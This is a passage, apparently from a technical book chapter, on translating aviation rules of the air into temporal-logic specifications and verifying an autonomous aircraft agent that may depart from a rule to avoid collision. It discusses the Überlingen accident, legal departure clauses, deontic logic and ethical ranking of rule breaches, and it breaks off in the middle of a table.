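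Aircraft must take off and land in the direction the ground signals indicate, or into the wind if there are none, unless "good aviation practice demands otherwise". A program can apply this exception only if someone has already worked out what good practice demands.

In a formula, an exception goes to the left of the arrow as a condition that must be absent for the rule to apply. If a controller has authorised a right turn, the left side of the left-turn formula is false, so the whole formula is true whichever way the aircraft turns. This is the correct result, because a rule that does not apply should not constrain the manoeuvre.

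### When two rules demand opposite turns

Two rules can both apply yet be impossible to follow together, and the regulations sometimes specify in advance which one prevails. Under the rule for converging aircraft, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. Under the head-on rule, both must turn right. Many encounters are close to the boundary between converging and "approximately" head-on, and it would be dangerous for one pilot to expect the other aircraft to hold course when it was turning. The converging rule is therefore expressly "subject to" the head-on rule, and also to the overtaking rule.

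A translator cannot rely on the wording to distinguish precedence from exceptions. "Subject to" marks precedence in the converging rule, but in rule 12 it introduces the exception for a controller's authorisation.

Rule 12 has no such clause about the head-on rule. A pilot who meets another aircraft head-on near an aerodrome must turn right under rule 10 but must not turn right under rule 12, and neither rule refers to the other. The conflict is somewhat narrower in the worldwide standard, Annex 2 (ICAO's *Rules of the Air*, 2005), where the duty to turn left applies only to aircraft approaching to land or leaving after take-off. A pilot who is only passing the aerodrome may therefore turn right.

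Webster and colleagues resolved this clash by giving collision avoidance precedence over navigation. Few pilots would disagree, and the law indirectly supports this ordering. Under the 2007 regulations, a commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when flying with clearance. Annex 2 is broader, since nothing in its rules relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision. This also settles the harder case in which the aircraft that should give way does not. The pilot with right of way is supposed to hold heading and speed, but that duty does not justify flying into the other aircraft.

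A pilot could also justify the right turn near an aerodrome as a departure from rule 12, because a head-on encounter with danger of collision will often count as "immediate danger". The aircraft would fly the same path, but the commander would have to send the authorities a written account, which is not required when the pilot follows the rule that takes precedence. Precedence seems the better reading, although the regulations do not say so, because it would be odd to demand a report from a pilot who did exactly what the head-on rule requires.

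### Where the formulas put the priority

A translator can turn precedence into an exception by adding a condition to the lower-priority rule, so that the formula shows which rule takes precedence. The SPIN version of the left-turn formula does this with ¬objectIsApproaching, which suspends the ban on right turns while there is traffic ahead.

Writing exceptions into each rule works well for two rules but becomes laborious for many, because each rule needs a condition for every rule that can override it. Seven rules form 21 pairs, and someone has to check each pair for conflicts. Adding an eighth rule that overrides the rest could mean editing all seven. The alternative is to leave the rules unchanged and state their order of precedence separately, as the phrase "subject to rules 10 and 11" does for the converging rule.

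The AJPF version omits the condition about approaching objects. The longer technical report by Webster and colleagues has the same shortened formula and doesn't explain the omission, but it includes the condition in the version for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker.

One possible explanation is that the Gwendolen program made the condition unnecessary. When the Executive receives notice of an approaching object and a request to change heading at the same time, it adopts only the goal of dealing with the object. In the plans printed in the paper, the request stays in memory as a message from the navigation manager, and the avoidance plan never turns it into the changeHeading belief used in the formula. The left side of the formula would then be false during an avoiding turn, with or without the extra condition. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the group included the condition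 in the PRISM model, where it was also largely unnecessary since "changing heading" and "emergency avoid" are alternative values of one variable.

The omission might also be a slip. The technical report has at least one similar misprint, a stray "not" in its taxi formula, which as printed requires a taxiing Executive not to believe that it has clearance. The shorter conference paper has the correct formula. Neither version makes clear why the condition about approaching objects is missing.

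Leaving it out makes the left-turn formula stricter, so the successful check proved slightly more than the rule requires. Reusing the formula with another program could be dangerous. Suppose a programmer let the Executive keep the belief changeHeading during an avoiding turn, so that it could resume its navigation afterwards. The checker would then report a violation when the aircraft correctly turned right to avoid traffic. An engineer who trusted the formula might then wrongly change the program to make the aircraft turn left.

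### Removing the priority on purpose

In the Gwendolen program, the priority of avoidance over navigation depends on a single plan. Its event is the need to decide what to do about two reports, one of an approaching object and one that the heading should change. In simplified form, with "+!" for adopting a goal, the plan is:

```
decide(objectApproaching, changeHeading) : B normalFlight
    <- +!handleObject
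```

The error that the group planted was a small change of the sort a programmer might make by accident:

```
decide(objectApproaching, changeHeading) : B normalFlight
    <- +!handleObject, +!handleChangeHeading
```

The Executive now handles both reports, one after the other. It first turns right to avoid the object, then responds to the change of heading by turning left, because the aircraft is near an aerodrome. It then believes that an object is approaching and that it is turning left, a combination the head-on formula forbids. (The guards for the faulty plan differ slightly between the two versions of the paper, but both include the extra goal.)

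AJPF caught the fault with the head-on formula, which has no exception for aerodromes and so fails as soon as navigation overrides avoidance. The left-turn formula would have been a poor test, because the faulty aircraft turns in the direction the left-turn rule prefers. This suggests a general test for precedence, which is to state the stronger rule without an exception for the weaker one and check whether it holds when both apply.

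The experiment is modest evidence because it involved one error, planted by people who already knew which rules clashed and where the program resolved the clash. Model checking could in principle also reveal a clash that nobody had noticed. If two formulas require opposite things in the same state, and some run of the program reaches that state, at least one formula must fail. But this works only if the environment model can produce the situation and the translator has not already removed the clash when writing the formulas.

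### Two crews and two orders of priority

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after their pilots tried to resolve the same conflict in different ways. All 71 people on board the two aircraft were killed. A Tupolev TU154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels, both at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The account below follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU).

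Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system of the type ICAO calls ACAS. TCAS uses signals from other aircraft's transponders to estimate their positions and altitudes. It first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for another aircraft and prepare. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

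| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew begins to descend, and at the same moment TCAS tells them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing crew begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew, who acknowledge it |
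| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both still descending |

The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot said the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the controls forward again.

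The right-of-way rules would have required a third course of action. The aircraft were converging at roughly a right angle, with the Tupolev on the Boeing's right. The converging rule alone would have required the Boeing to give way and the Tupolev to hold its heading and speed. Nothing in the recorded conversation suggests that either crew reasoned this way. For airliners under radar control at night, the instruments and the controller had largely replaced the basic rules.

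BFU identified two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation, and the Tupolev crew kept descending after a TCAS command to climb. BFU also identified underlying causes. These included organisational failures, including at the Swiss air navigation company, which had long tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. In addition, the TCAS regulations and instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory.

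Some of the guidance set out an order of priority. Under one note reproduced in the investigation report, pilots were to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a simultaneous instruction from a controller. Germany's published guidance allowed pilots to disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judge that no change of path was necessary, but never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The commander of the Tupolev had reported an aircraft in sight 20 seconds before the advisory. Under the German guidance, seeing it could have justified holding altitude but not descending.

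Controllers had a corresponding duty not to issue a contrary instruction once a pilot had reported following an advisory. This rule protects a pilot only after the controller receives the report. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew's report came 16 seconds after the controller had repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, so he gave the instruction both times without knowing what TCAS had told either crew.

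ICAO's procedures now give TCAS resolution advisories priority over air traffic control instructions. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a pilot-training website, describes the change as ICAO adopting what crews trained in the United States already did. Annex 2 contains only the general principle. It states that the duty to avert a collision includes manoeuvres based on resolution advisories, and it refers pilots to a separate ICAO document for the operating procedures.

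There are good reasons for a fixed priority here. The advisories work as a pair, and each is safe only if the other crew does not do the opposite of what its own advisory says. The controller may not know about either advisory. Crews also have very little time. At Überlingen, only 36 seconds passed between the resolution advisories and the collision. However, TCAS can be mistaken or lack information that the crew has, so the American guidance of 2001 kept some exceptions. Pilots could decline an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could keep clear. Pilots who did not respond took responsibility for achieving safety themselves.

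The accident also shows a limit of checking one aircraft at a time. If one program is designed always to follow the controller and another always to follow TCAS, each could satisfy its own formula in every run, and together they could reproduce the collision. A priority between instructions protects people only if everyone in the encounter uses the same one, and checking a model of a single Executive cannot establish that everyone does.

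### The clauses that permit departure

Exceptions and precedence handle situations that the rule-makers foresaw, or that someone can settle by comparing two rules. The departure clause covers the rest. No list could name everything that might make a rule dangerous to follow, so the law describes such situations in general terms and relies on the pilot to recognise them. In the Liverpool group's example, an oncoming aircraft is already banking to its left, so the right turn required by the head-on rule would make a collision more likely.

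Paragraph 2.3.1 of Annex 2 makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules, but allows departing from them when circumstances make it "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". This wording was in force in 2010, as ICAO's text includes amendments up to November 2009. Section 2.4 gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft.

The European Union's counterpart is SERA.2010, which keeps ICAO's test of absolute necessity. It belongs to a regulation that transposes provisions of Annex 2 into European law, as the recitals reproduced by Gibraltar Laws explain. National versions can differ slightly; the Irish Aviation Authority (2004) required only that the departure be "necessary", not "absolutely necessary".

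Article 160 of *The Air Navigation Order 2009* makes it lawful to depart from the Rules of the Air "to the extent necessary" for avoiding immediate danger. It also allows departure to comply with the law of another country in which the aircraft is flying, or with certain military flying regulations. These two grounds look more like precedence between rules, because a different set of rules prevails and nobody has to be in danger. Pilots have to report a departure only if they made it to avoid immediate danger, and so relied on their own judgement rather than on another law.

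In the United States, a pilot in command may deviate from any rule of Part 91 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations "to the extent required" to meet an in-flight emergency that calls for immediate action (eCFR, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*).

Britain replaced its clause with article 249 of *The Air Navigation Order 2016* (2016), which also covers obligations under SERA. It requires the report "without delay" and within ten days at most. CAA's *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2015* (2015), as amended, apply "subject to" this article. This brings departure close to an exception in form, since the rules themselves now allow for it in case of danger. It still differs in practice because the pilot has to judge whether the danger exists and explain the decision afterwards.

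### Trigger, necessity, extent and account

Taken together, the clauses contain four elements, although not every clause states all of them.

| Clause | Trigger | Necessity | Limited extent | Account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 2, 2.3.1 | Circumstances affecting safety | The departure must be absolutely necessary | Not stated separately | None in the clause |
| UK Order of 2009, article 160 | Immediate danger | The departure must be necessary to avoid the danger | Only as far as necessary | Written details within 10 days |
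| UK Order of 2016, article 249 | Immediate danger | The same | Only as far as necessary | Written details without delay and within 10 days |
| US regulations, 91.3 | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | The deviation must be required to meet the emergency | Only as far as required | Written report if the regulator requests one |

A clause's trigger is the situation in which it applies. ICAO's trigger is the broadest on paper because the danger does not have to be immediate. The difference is probably smaller in practice. A pilot who sees a thunderstorm twenty minutes ahead can ask for another route, so departing from a clearance without asking would rarely be "absolutely necessary". The American trigger is narrower than the British one in another way, because it requires an emergency in flight. If a fuel truck caught fire beside a taxiing aircraft and the pilot moved off without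 permission, the British clause would clearly apply, but it is less clear that the American one would.

Whether breaking a rule is necessary depends on the alternatives. If slowing down would keep the aircraft clear of danger without breaking any rule, a prohibited turn is not necessary, even if it would be slightly safer. A program that applied this test would have to compare the available manoeuvres, which is harder than recognising a dangerous situation. It would also have to rule out any manoeuvre that the pilot could not complete before the collision.

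The limit on extent restricts which rules the pilot may break, how far and for how long. A pilot who turns left to avoid an oncoming aircraft may not also ignore the minimum height, unless the danger requires that too. The pilot also may not keep turning left after the traffic has passed just because the new heading is shorter. Similarly, under the German guidance on TCAS, pilots were to begin returning to their assigned clearance as soon as the system announced "clear of conflict".

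The rules provide for a report after a departure because nobody can review the decision while it is being made. Under the British orders, the commander or pilot in command must ensure that written details of the departure and its circumstances reach the authority of the country where it happened, or the CAA if it happened over the high seas. Under the American rule, the pilot must send a report only if the regulator asks for one.

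A pilot who departs from a clearance must also tell the controller, which is more urgent than filing the written report. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter in the US regulator's manual for pilots, tells them to notify air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. The controller can then move other traffic out of the way. A regulator uses the written report later to decide whether the danger was real and the response proportionate.

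All these clauses permit a pilot to depart from the rules (the pilot "may" depart, or it is "lawful" to depart), but none requires it. The duty to depart comes chiefly from the separate obligation to avoid collisions. If a pilot can avoid another aircraft only by making a prohibited turn, that obligation requires the turn, which the departure clause makes lawful. Under Article 160 of *The Air Navigation Order 2009*, nothing in the Rules of the Air exonerates a person who neglects a precaution required by ordinary aviation practice or by the special circumstances of the case. A pilot who followed the rules but flew into an avoidable collision could therefore still be at fault.

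## Specifying and verifying a permitted deviation

The law leaves it to the pilot to recognise when following a rule would be dangerous. In their 2011 study, Webster and colleagues tried to give the Executive a small part of that ability. They observed that a rule such as "in situation A, do B" usually means "in situation A, do B unless the pilot believes that B is likely to cause a serious problem". They picked one situation in which this exception applies, changed the Executive to handle it, and changed the formula so that the model checker would accept the result. The Executive's response became a permitted deviation, meaning behaviour that breaks the literal rule but satisfies the formal specification.

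### A lawful turn into the other aircraft's path

The group's example is a head-on encounter in which the other aircraft starts to roll to its left. The 2011 model did not include positions or speeds, but a simple numerical example shows why the lawful turn is wrong here.

Suppose the Executive's aircraft is flying north at 200 knots, and another aircraft 2 nautical miles ahead is flying south toward it at the same height and speed. They close at 400 knots, so they will collide in 18 seconds if neither turns. This is within the final minute before a collision, when collision avoidance systems are most active, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

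The aircraft face each other, so if both follow the head-on rule and turn right, the Executive goes east, the other aircraft goes west, and they move apart. But the other aircraft's left wing has dropped, so it is about to turn left, which would take it east, the same direction as the Executive's lawful right turn.

If both aircraft bank at 30 degrees straight away, each flies a circle with a radius of about 1 nautical mile. The Executive's options then work out as follows:

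| Executive's choice | Closest distance between the aircraft | Time from now |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0 (collision) | 28 seconds |
| Fly straight on | 0.48 nautical miles | 17 seconds |
| Turn left | 0.83 nautical miles | 14 seconds |

When the Executive turns right, the two paths are mirror images, with the aircraft always equally far east and the north–south gap between them shrinking until they meet. A left turn gives the most room. Flying straight on is better than turning right, although it too would break the head-on rule, which requires a turn.

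### What the group changed

In the first version of the Gwendolen program, the sensor unit reported only that an object was approaching, and the Executive always turned right. The group rewrote the sensor unit so that its message also gave the other aircraft's intention. They then added several plans that use this information. In simplified form, one of them is:

```
decide(objectApproaching(intentionTurnLeft), changeHeading) : B normalFlight
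    <- +intention(turnLeft), +!handleObject
```

This is the earlier plan for putting avoidance before navigation, except that the Executive now also stores the other aircraft's intention as a belief. Another plan then sets the direction. In the earlier program, that plan always set the direction to "right", so the group must have changed it too, but they did not publish the revised version.

The original head-on formula would have failed on the new program, because it requires a right turn whenever an object is approaching. The group replaced it with three formulas, one for each thing the sensor unit might report. They printed the one for an aircraft that intends to turn right:

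□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right)) ⇒ B direction(right))

They described the other two only as similar. Given the behaviour they wanted, these would be:

□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(left)) ⇒ B direction(left))

□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(unknown)) ⇒ B direction(right))

The last formula keeps the ordinary rule as the default when the Executive has no information about the other pilot's intention. AJPF verified all three, and the formulas for turns near an aerodrome and for taxi clearance still held. The new left turn could not have broken the aerodrome rule, which only forbids turning right.

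### What the three results establish

The formula for an aircraft turning left requires the Executive to turn left. A pilot in that position could instead fly straight on, climb or slow down. An Executive that did any of these without turning left would violate the formula, even if it kept well away from the other aircraft. The group's formula is more detailed than the original rule and removes the discretion that rule allows.

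The detailed rule also covers only the danger that the group foresaw. If the other aircraft's intention is unknown and there is a mountainside, a third aircraft or a parachutist to the right, the third formula requires the Executive to turn towards it. None of the three formulas contains a statement about danger. The group worked out in advance that one combination of circumstances is dangerous, and the Executive only has to recognise that combination.

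That may be enough for a first experiment, and it helps with certification because a regulator can read the three formulas and know which way the Executive will try to turn in each case. But it verifies only one instance of the "unless" reading, and each further danger would need its own plan and formula.

The result also depends on the sensor unit, which the group assumed to read intentions correctly. This is difficult at a distance. Seen from 2 nautical miles, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is about a third as wide as the full moon, and the sensor has to detect that one wing is lower than the other. Even a correct observation can be misleading. If a gust drops the other aircraft's left wing for a second and its pilot then turns right, as the law requires, an Executive that has begun turning left will collide with it, by the same geometry as before. The encounter would have been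 safe without this mistake, so the sensor unit should report "unknown" whenever the evidence is weak.

Collision avoidance normally involves predicting what another aircraft will do. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes how a system uses the current geometry and the predicted behaviour of the aircraft to determine whether a collision is imminent. The Liverpool check takes that prediction as given.

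The published text also has a small discrepancy: the plan adds the belief intention(turnLeft), but the printed formula refers to intention(right), without "turn". This is probably shorthand in the paper. But if the program used turnRight where the formula used right, the Executive would never acquire the belief in the formula. The left side of the implication would then always be false, and the formula would hold whatever the Executive did. An engineer would want to rule this out, because a successful check would not reveal the mismatch.

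### Whether the left turn breaks the rules

Webster and colleagues wrote that the new behaviour causes the Executive to disobey the head-on rule for the sake of safety. They added that "in practice, there is no conflict" with the Rules of the Air, because a human pilot would be expected to do much the same. In their view, all the rules are subject to interpretation, and good pilots know they must sometimes disobey the strict wording.

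These statements are compatible if the first is about the wording of one rule and the second is about the rules as pilots apply them. The law supports the second, since it permits departure from the rules to avoid immediate danger. But "interpretation" describes this loosely. If the head-on rule meant "turn right unless that is dangerous", the pilot who turned left would have followed it. Under British law, the pilot has departed from the rule and must report the departure. None of the group's formulas includes a report. The paper also offers no evidence from pilots that they would turn left here, although the claim is plausible and researchers at BAE Systems, an aerospace company, advised on the work.

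### A fuller specification

It is possible to write formulas that come closer to the legal idea of departure. The specification below is an illustration and does not come from the Liverpool papers. It covers the same head-on encounter during cruise, where the aircraft has no other reason to turn, and uses six statements:

- traffic: the Executive believes that another aircraft is approaching head-on.
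- danger: the Executive believes that turning right would put the aircraft in immediate danger.
- lawfulOption: the Executive believes that it has a safe manoeuvre that follows the rule.
- right and left: the aircraft is turning right, or turning left.
- reported: someone has filed a report of the departure.

It also needs one more temporal operator. The formula ○p, read "next p", is true if p holds in the next state.

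| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | □((traffic ∧ ¬danger) ⇒ right) | Turn right for head-on traffic unless you believe that doing so is dangerous |
| Necessity | □((traffic ∧ ¬right) ⇒ ¬lawfulOption) | Do not break the rule if you believe a safe manoeuvre would follow it |
| Return | □((left ∧ ¬danger) ⇒ ○¬left) | Stop turning left once the danger has ended |
| Report | □((traffic ∧ ¬right) ⇒ ◇reported) | Every departure eventually leads to a report |

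The danger condition is the "unless" reading in general form. Because it does not list the things that might make a right turn dangerous, it applies to the mountainside as well as to the other aircraft. Deciding what counts as danger is harder, and the formula leaves that to whatever produces the belief.

The necessity condition requires the Executive to consider alternatives that the 2011 program could not represent, because its model did not include height. For example, a right turn combined with a climb would still follow the head-on rule. At 1,000 feet per minute, the aircraft would gain about 470 feet in the 28 seconds before the paths meet, which might make the left turn unnecessary.

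The return condition limits how long the departure lasts but not how large it is. Flying straight would arguably have been a smaller breach than turning left, and it would have left nearly half a nautical mile between the aircraft. A specification that implemented "to the extent necessary" literally would have to define how much separation is enough.

### Four traces

A trace records one run, state by state. The four traces below test whether the specification accepts good conduct and rejects bad conduct.

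- **Justified departure.** The other aircraft rolls left. The Executive believes that turning right is dangerous and that it has no lawful option, so it turns left. When the traffic has passed and the danger is over, it stops turning left and rejoins its route. The operator files a report.
- **Overlong departure.** The run begins in the same way, but the Executive keeps turning left after the danger has ended because the new heading is shorter. The operator files a report.
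- **Blind obedience.** The Executive has the same beliefs as in the first trace, but turns right anyway, and the aircraft miss each other by luck.
- **False alarm.** The other aircraft is correctly turning right. The Executive believes in every state that turning right is dangerous, and never believes that it has a lawful option. It turns left and keeps turning, and the other pilot has to swerve. The operator files a report.

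| Trace | Original rule, □(traffic ⇒ right) | Danger | Necessity | Return | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified departure | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Overlong departure | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Blind obedience | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| False alarm | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Unlike the original rule, the specification accepts the justified departure. It also rejects the one that lasts too long, but it accepts the two worst traces.

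Blind obedience passes because the danger condition only removes the duty to turn right. It does not forbid a right turn that the Executive believes to be dangerous. One remedy is to add a formula that does:

□((traffic ∧ danger) ⇒ ¬right)

This turns the permission into a duty, as the Liverpool formula for an aircraft turning left also did. That now looks like a better choice than it did at first, because the pilot has a separate duty to avoid collisions. The added formula is wrong only if every other manoeuvre is more dangerous. The Executive would then have to compare dangers, and a yes-or-no belief doesn't hold enough information for that.

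The false alarm is harder to deal with. If the Executive always believes there is danger, "traffic and no danger" is never true, so the danger condition holds trivially. The return condition also holds trivially, because the Executive never believes the danger has ended. The Executive may therefore fly in any way, provided that its operator keeps filing reports.

A model checker can help to find this kind of fault. The engineer asks it to verify a formula that ought to fail:

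□¬(traffic ∧ ¬danger)

This formula is true if the Executive believes that a right turn is dangerous whenever it meets head-on traffic. For a sensible program the check should fail, and the checker will print a run in which the ordinary duty to turn right applies. If the check succeeds, that duty never applies and the danger condition makes no difference. The engineer could use the same technique to settle the question about intention(right) in the Liverpool formula, by checking whether the Executive ever acquires that belief.

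However, this only exposes an Executive that raises a false alarm every time. One that does so in nine encounters out of ten would escape, because the tenth provides the run that the engineer was looking for. A stronger remedy is to require evidence for the belief:

□(danger ⇒ evidence)

Someone then has to define what evidence permits a deviation. If the only acceptable evidence is that the other aircraft is rolling left, the specification is reduced to the Liverpool rule for one foreseen danger. Accepting a calculation that a right turn would bring the aircraft too close to something covers many more dangers, but someone has to choose the distance and trust the calculation.

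Another possibility is to learn the signs of danger from past incidents. *World2Rules* (2026) derives 15 logical rules from 300 reports of violations. One identifies a collision risk when an aircraft is landing on a runway where another is holding. These rules concern runways and do not cover right of way in the air, but similar rules could supply evidence for a belief that danger exists. They would cover only the kinds of danger already reported.

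### Duties on every run, permissions on some

LTL is better suited to duties than to permissions. A program satisfies an LTL formula only if the formula is true of every run, which is right for a duty such as "never taxi without clearance" but wrong for a permission. If a translator wrote "the Executive may turn left" as ◇left, the program would satisfy the formula only if it turned left at some point on every flight.

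A translator might mistakenly use LTL's "always" for obligations and "eventually" for permissions because LTL resembles deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In deontic logic, an action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. Similarly, in LTL, something eventually happens if it is not always absent.

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) uses an invented privacy law to argue that LTL may be unsuitable for legal rules. The law forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses an organisation that destroys the information before looking at it. It also forbids collecting medical information unless the organisation is permitted to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation collects both kinds without a court order, then destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the first breach, but the organisation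 never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information remains a violation. All the formulas in Governatori's LTL version of the law hold on this run, so the run is wrongly classed as compliant.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation is at fault, because permitting something is different from predicting that it will happen. They wrote LTL formulas that describe the runs directly and sort them into three groups. A run is compliant if it contains no violation, weakly compliant if the organisation later makes up for every violation in the way the law allows, and violating otherwise. Their formulas correctly detect a violation in the disputed run.

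Their reply seems right, and the specification for the head-on encounter works the same way. It contains no formula for "may turn left", but it accepts the run with the justified departure because that run violates none of its conditions.

However, "weakly compliant" describes a departure poorly, because the category suits a breach that someone later puts right. If filing a report counted as putting the breach right, a pilot who turned left to save two minutes and one who turned left to avoid a collision would both be weakly compliant after reporting it. The report only allows the authority to examine the decision. A specification has to test the reason for the turn at the time of the turn, as the danger and necessity conditions try to do.

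LTL also cannot express that an option is open. Branching-time logics can, because they treat the future as a tree of possible continuations. In computation tree logic (CTL), AG means "in every state that the program can reach" and EX means "in at least one possible next state". The formula

AG((traffic ∧ danger) ⇒ EX left)

is true if, whenever the Executive believes a right turn would be dangerous, it could turn left next. A program that always obeys the head-on rule would fail this check, although it satisfies all four conditions in the table.

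This is useful, but less so for a program like the Executive. If the program's beliefs completely determine its next action, in any given state it either will turn left or will not, and its possible futures differ only in which messages arrive. A permission that the program will always use in certain circumstances is hard to distinguish from a duty. To have discretion in the human sense, a program would need several acceptable plans and some freedom to choose among them.

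Being able to turn left is also different from being allowed to. A faulty program can turn left for no reason, and CTL would correctly report that the option exists. Deontic logic has separate operators for this, usually O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that". They make it possible to state that the Executive has a duty and is breaking it:

O right ∧ ¬right

This is not a contradiction, because a duty still exists when someone breaks it. One could also write danger ⇒ P left and let the permission override the prohibition as an exception, which Governatori calls a strong permission. The record would be clearer, because an investigator could see whether the duty to turn right never applied, applied but was overridden by a permission, or applied and was broken, whereas the LTL conditions only sort the runs into acceptable and unacceptable.

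Many deontic logics have no notion of time, so a specification for an aircraft would need temporal operators as well as deontic ones. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes the usual solution, combining deontic logic with LTL, CTL or CTL*, which includes the other two. An obligation can then have a deadline, such as filing the report within ten days. AJPF has no deontic operators. Its users can work around this by having the program store its breaches as ordinary beliefs, as the Liverpool group did in their next study of rule-breaking.

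### Choosing the least serious violation

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, took a more general approach to the head-on encounter. They gave the agent a ranking of things to avoid and let it choose the plan with the least serious breach, instead of writing a plan for each danger. The same group later argued, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), that every autonomous system will eventually have to choose whether to obey a rule.

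The agent's language, Ethan, extends Gwendolen. For the head-on encounter, the ranking was as follows, with higher numbers for more serious breaches:

| Concern | Rank |
|---|---|
| Breaking the rule to turn right | 2 |
| Breaking the 500-foot rule | 2 |
| Colliding with objects on the ground | 3 |
| Colliding with an aircraft | 4 |

To compare two plans, the agent first looks at the most serious concern each would breach. If these have the same rank, it counts how many concerns of that rank each plan breaches, then moves down to the less serious ones. Breaking one rule leaves all the concerns in force.

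In the scenario, an intruder approaches head-on and the agent turns right, as the law requires. The intruder keeps coming. The agent has no other lawful plan, so it requests alternatives from a planner, which returns three, each labelled with the concerns it might breach. Turning left breaks only the turn-right rule. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft. An emergency landing risks the same collision, hitting something on the ground, and breaking the 500-foot rule. The agent turns left. When the intruder matches this turn as well, the agent returns to base, since that is the better of the two remaining plans.

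The group used AJPF to verify four formulas, one for each concern, with an intruder that could appear or disappear at any point. In outline, each has the form:

□(B concern(x) ⇒ B othersViolate(x or something at least as serious))

If the agent's chosen plan breaches a concern, every plan it has not yet tried also breaches that concern or one at least as serious. This property is closer than the 2011 formulas to the legal test of necessity because it requires comparing the breach with the alternatives. Each check took between 21 and 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

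In the original encounter, though, the ranking agent would do worse than the 2011 Executive. It assumes that its lawful plans are acceptable and uses the ranking only when it has no lawful plan or has tried one without success. When the other aircraft rolls left, the agent would therefore turn right first and wait to see whether that worked. If it waited 10 seconds before turning left, with the same speeds and turns as before, the aircraft would pass about a quarter of a nautical mile apart, compared with 0.83 nautical miles if it turned left immediately. A longer wait could eliminate the remaining margin.

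The designers could avoid this by asking the planner to label the lawful right turn as well. The right turn would carry a risk of collision, at rank 4, while the left turn would carry only rank 2. The agent would then turn left at once, and the designers would not need to write a plan for an aircraft rolling left. But the planner would have to recognise that the right turn was dangerous. In the published experiments, the group wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario, so the verification covers how the agent chooses between labelled plans, but not where correct labels would come from.

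The ranking could also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish between verifying that a program follows its ethical rules and checking that the rules are the right ones. They suggest checking the rules against specific scenarios in which people agree on the answer. Their example is a smart home that had to evacuate its residents from a fire at night. The residents needed light to reach safety, which was worth +10, but switching on the lights used electricity, which the designers had scored as a small harm of −1. The program was not allowed to use a harmful effect as a means to a good one, so it ruled out the evacuation. Each part of the model had looked reasonable, and they use the case to argue that approval by the people affected is not enough.

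The earlier paper contains an accidental example in another scenario, where an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The text ranks a collision with a crewed aircraft as the most serious outcome, but the printed program reverses the numbers. Under the paper's definition, the program would treat hitting the crewed aircraft as the mildest option and continue straight ahead. This is presumably a printing error, because the paper reports that the agent turned left off the runway. Still, a check that the agent follows its ranking could succeed with the numbers in either order.

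In *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, Dubot proposed eight rules for autonomous aircraft and ranked them in prose, using "except if" clauses to make several rules give way to earlier ones. The fifth rule, to follow the right-of-way rules, gives way to the first, which protects people from injury, and the third, which protects the aircraft and other property. The left turn would therefore be acceptable even if neither aircraft had anyone on board. The fourth rule requires predictable behaviour but also has exceptions for safety, which Dubot acknowledges allow unpredictable actions. This is a drawback in a head-on encounter, where each pilot relies on knowing what the other will do. The eighth rule requires a complete record of the aircraft's actions, which could form the basis of a report.

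### Scoring how far a flight satisfies a rule

Dennis and colleagues considered only whether a plan breaches a concern, so missing the 500-foot minimum by 10 feet counts the same as missing it by 400. Signal temporal logic can distinguish the two because it gives each formula a score, called robustness, as well as a value of true or false. If a rule requires a distance of at least 500 feet, an aircraft at 510 feet scores +10 and one at 100 feet scores −400. For an "always" formula, the score is the worst value over time, and for an "eventually" formula it is the best.

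Scores from different rules are difficult to combine. Suppose that a planner for the head-on encounter has two requirements. The aircraft must always stay at least half a nautical mile from the traffic, and within 10 seconds it must be heading at least 10 degrees to the right of its original course. With the same turns as before, the scores are:

| Executive's choice | Distance score, nautical miles | Distance score, feet | Turn score, degrees |
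|---|---|---|---|
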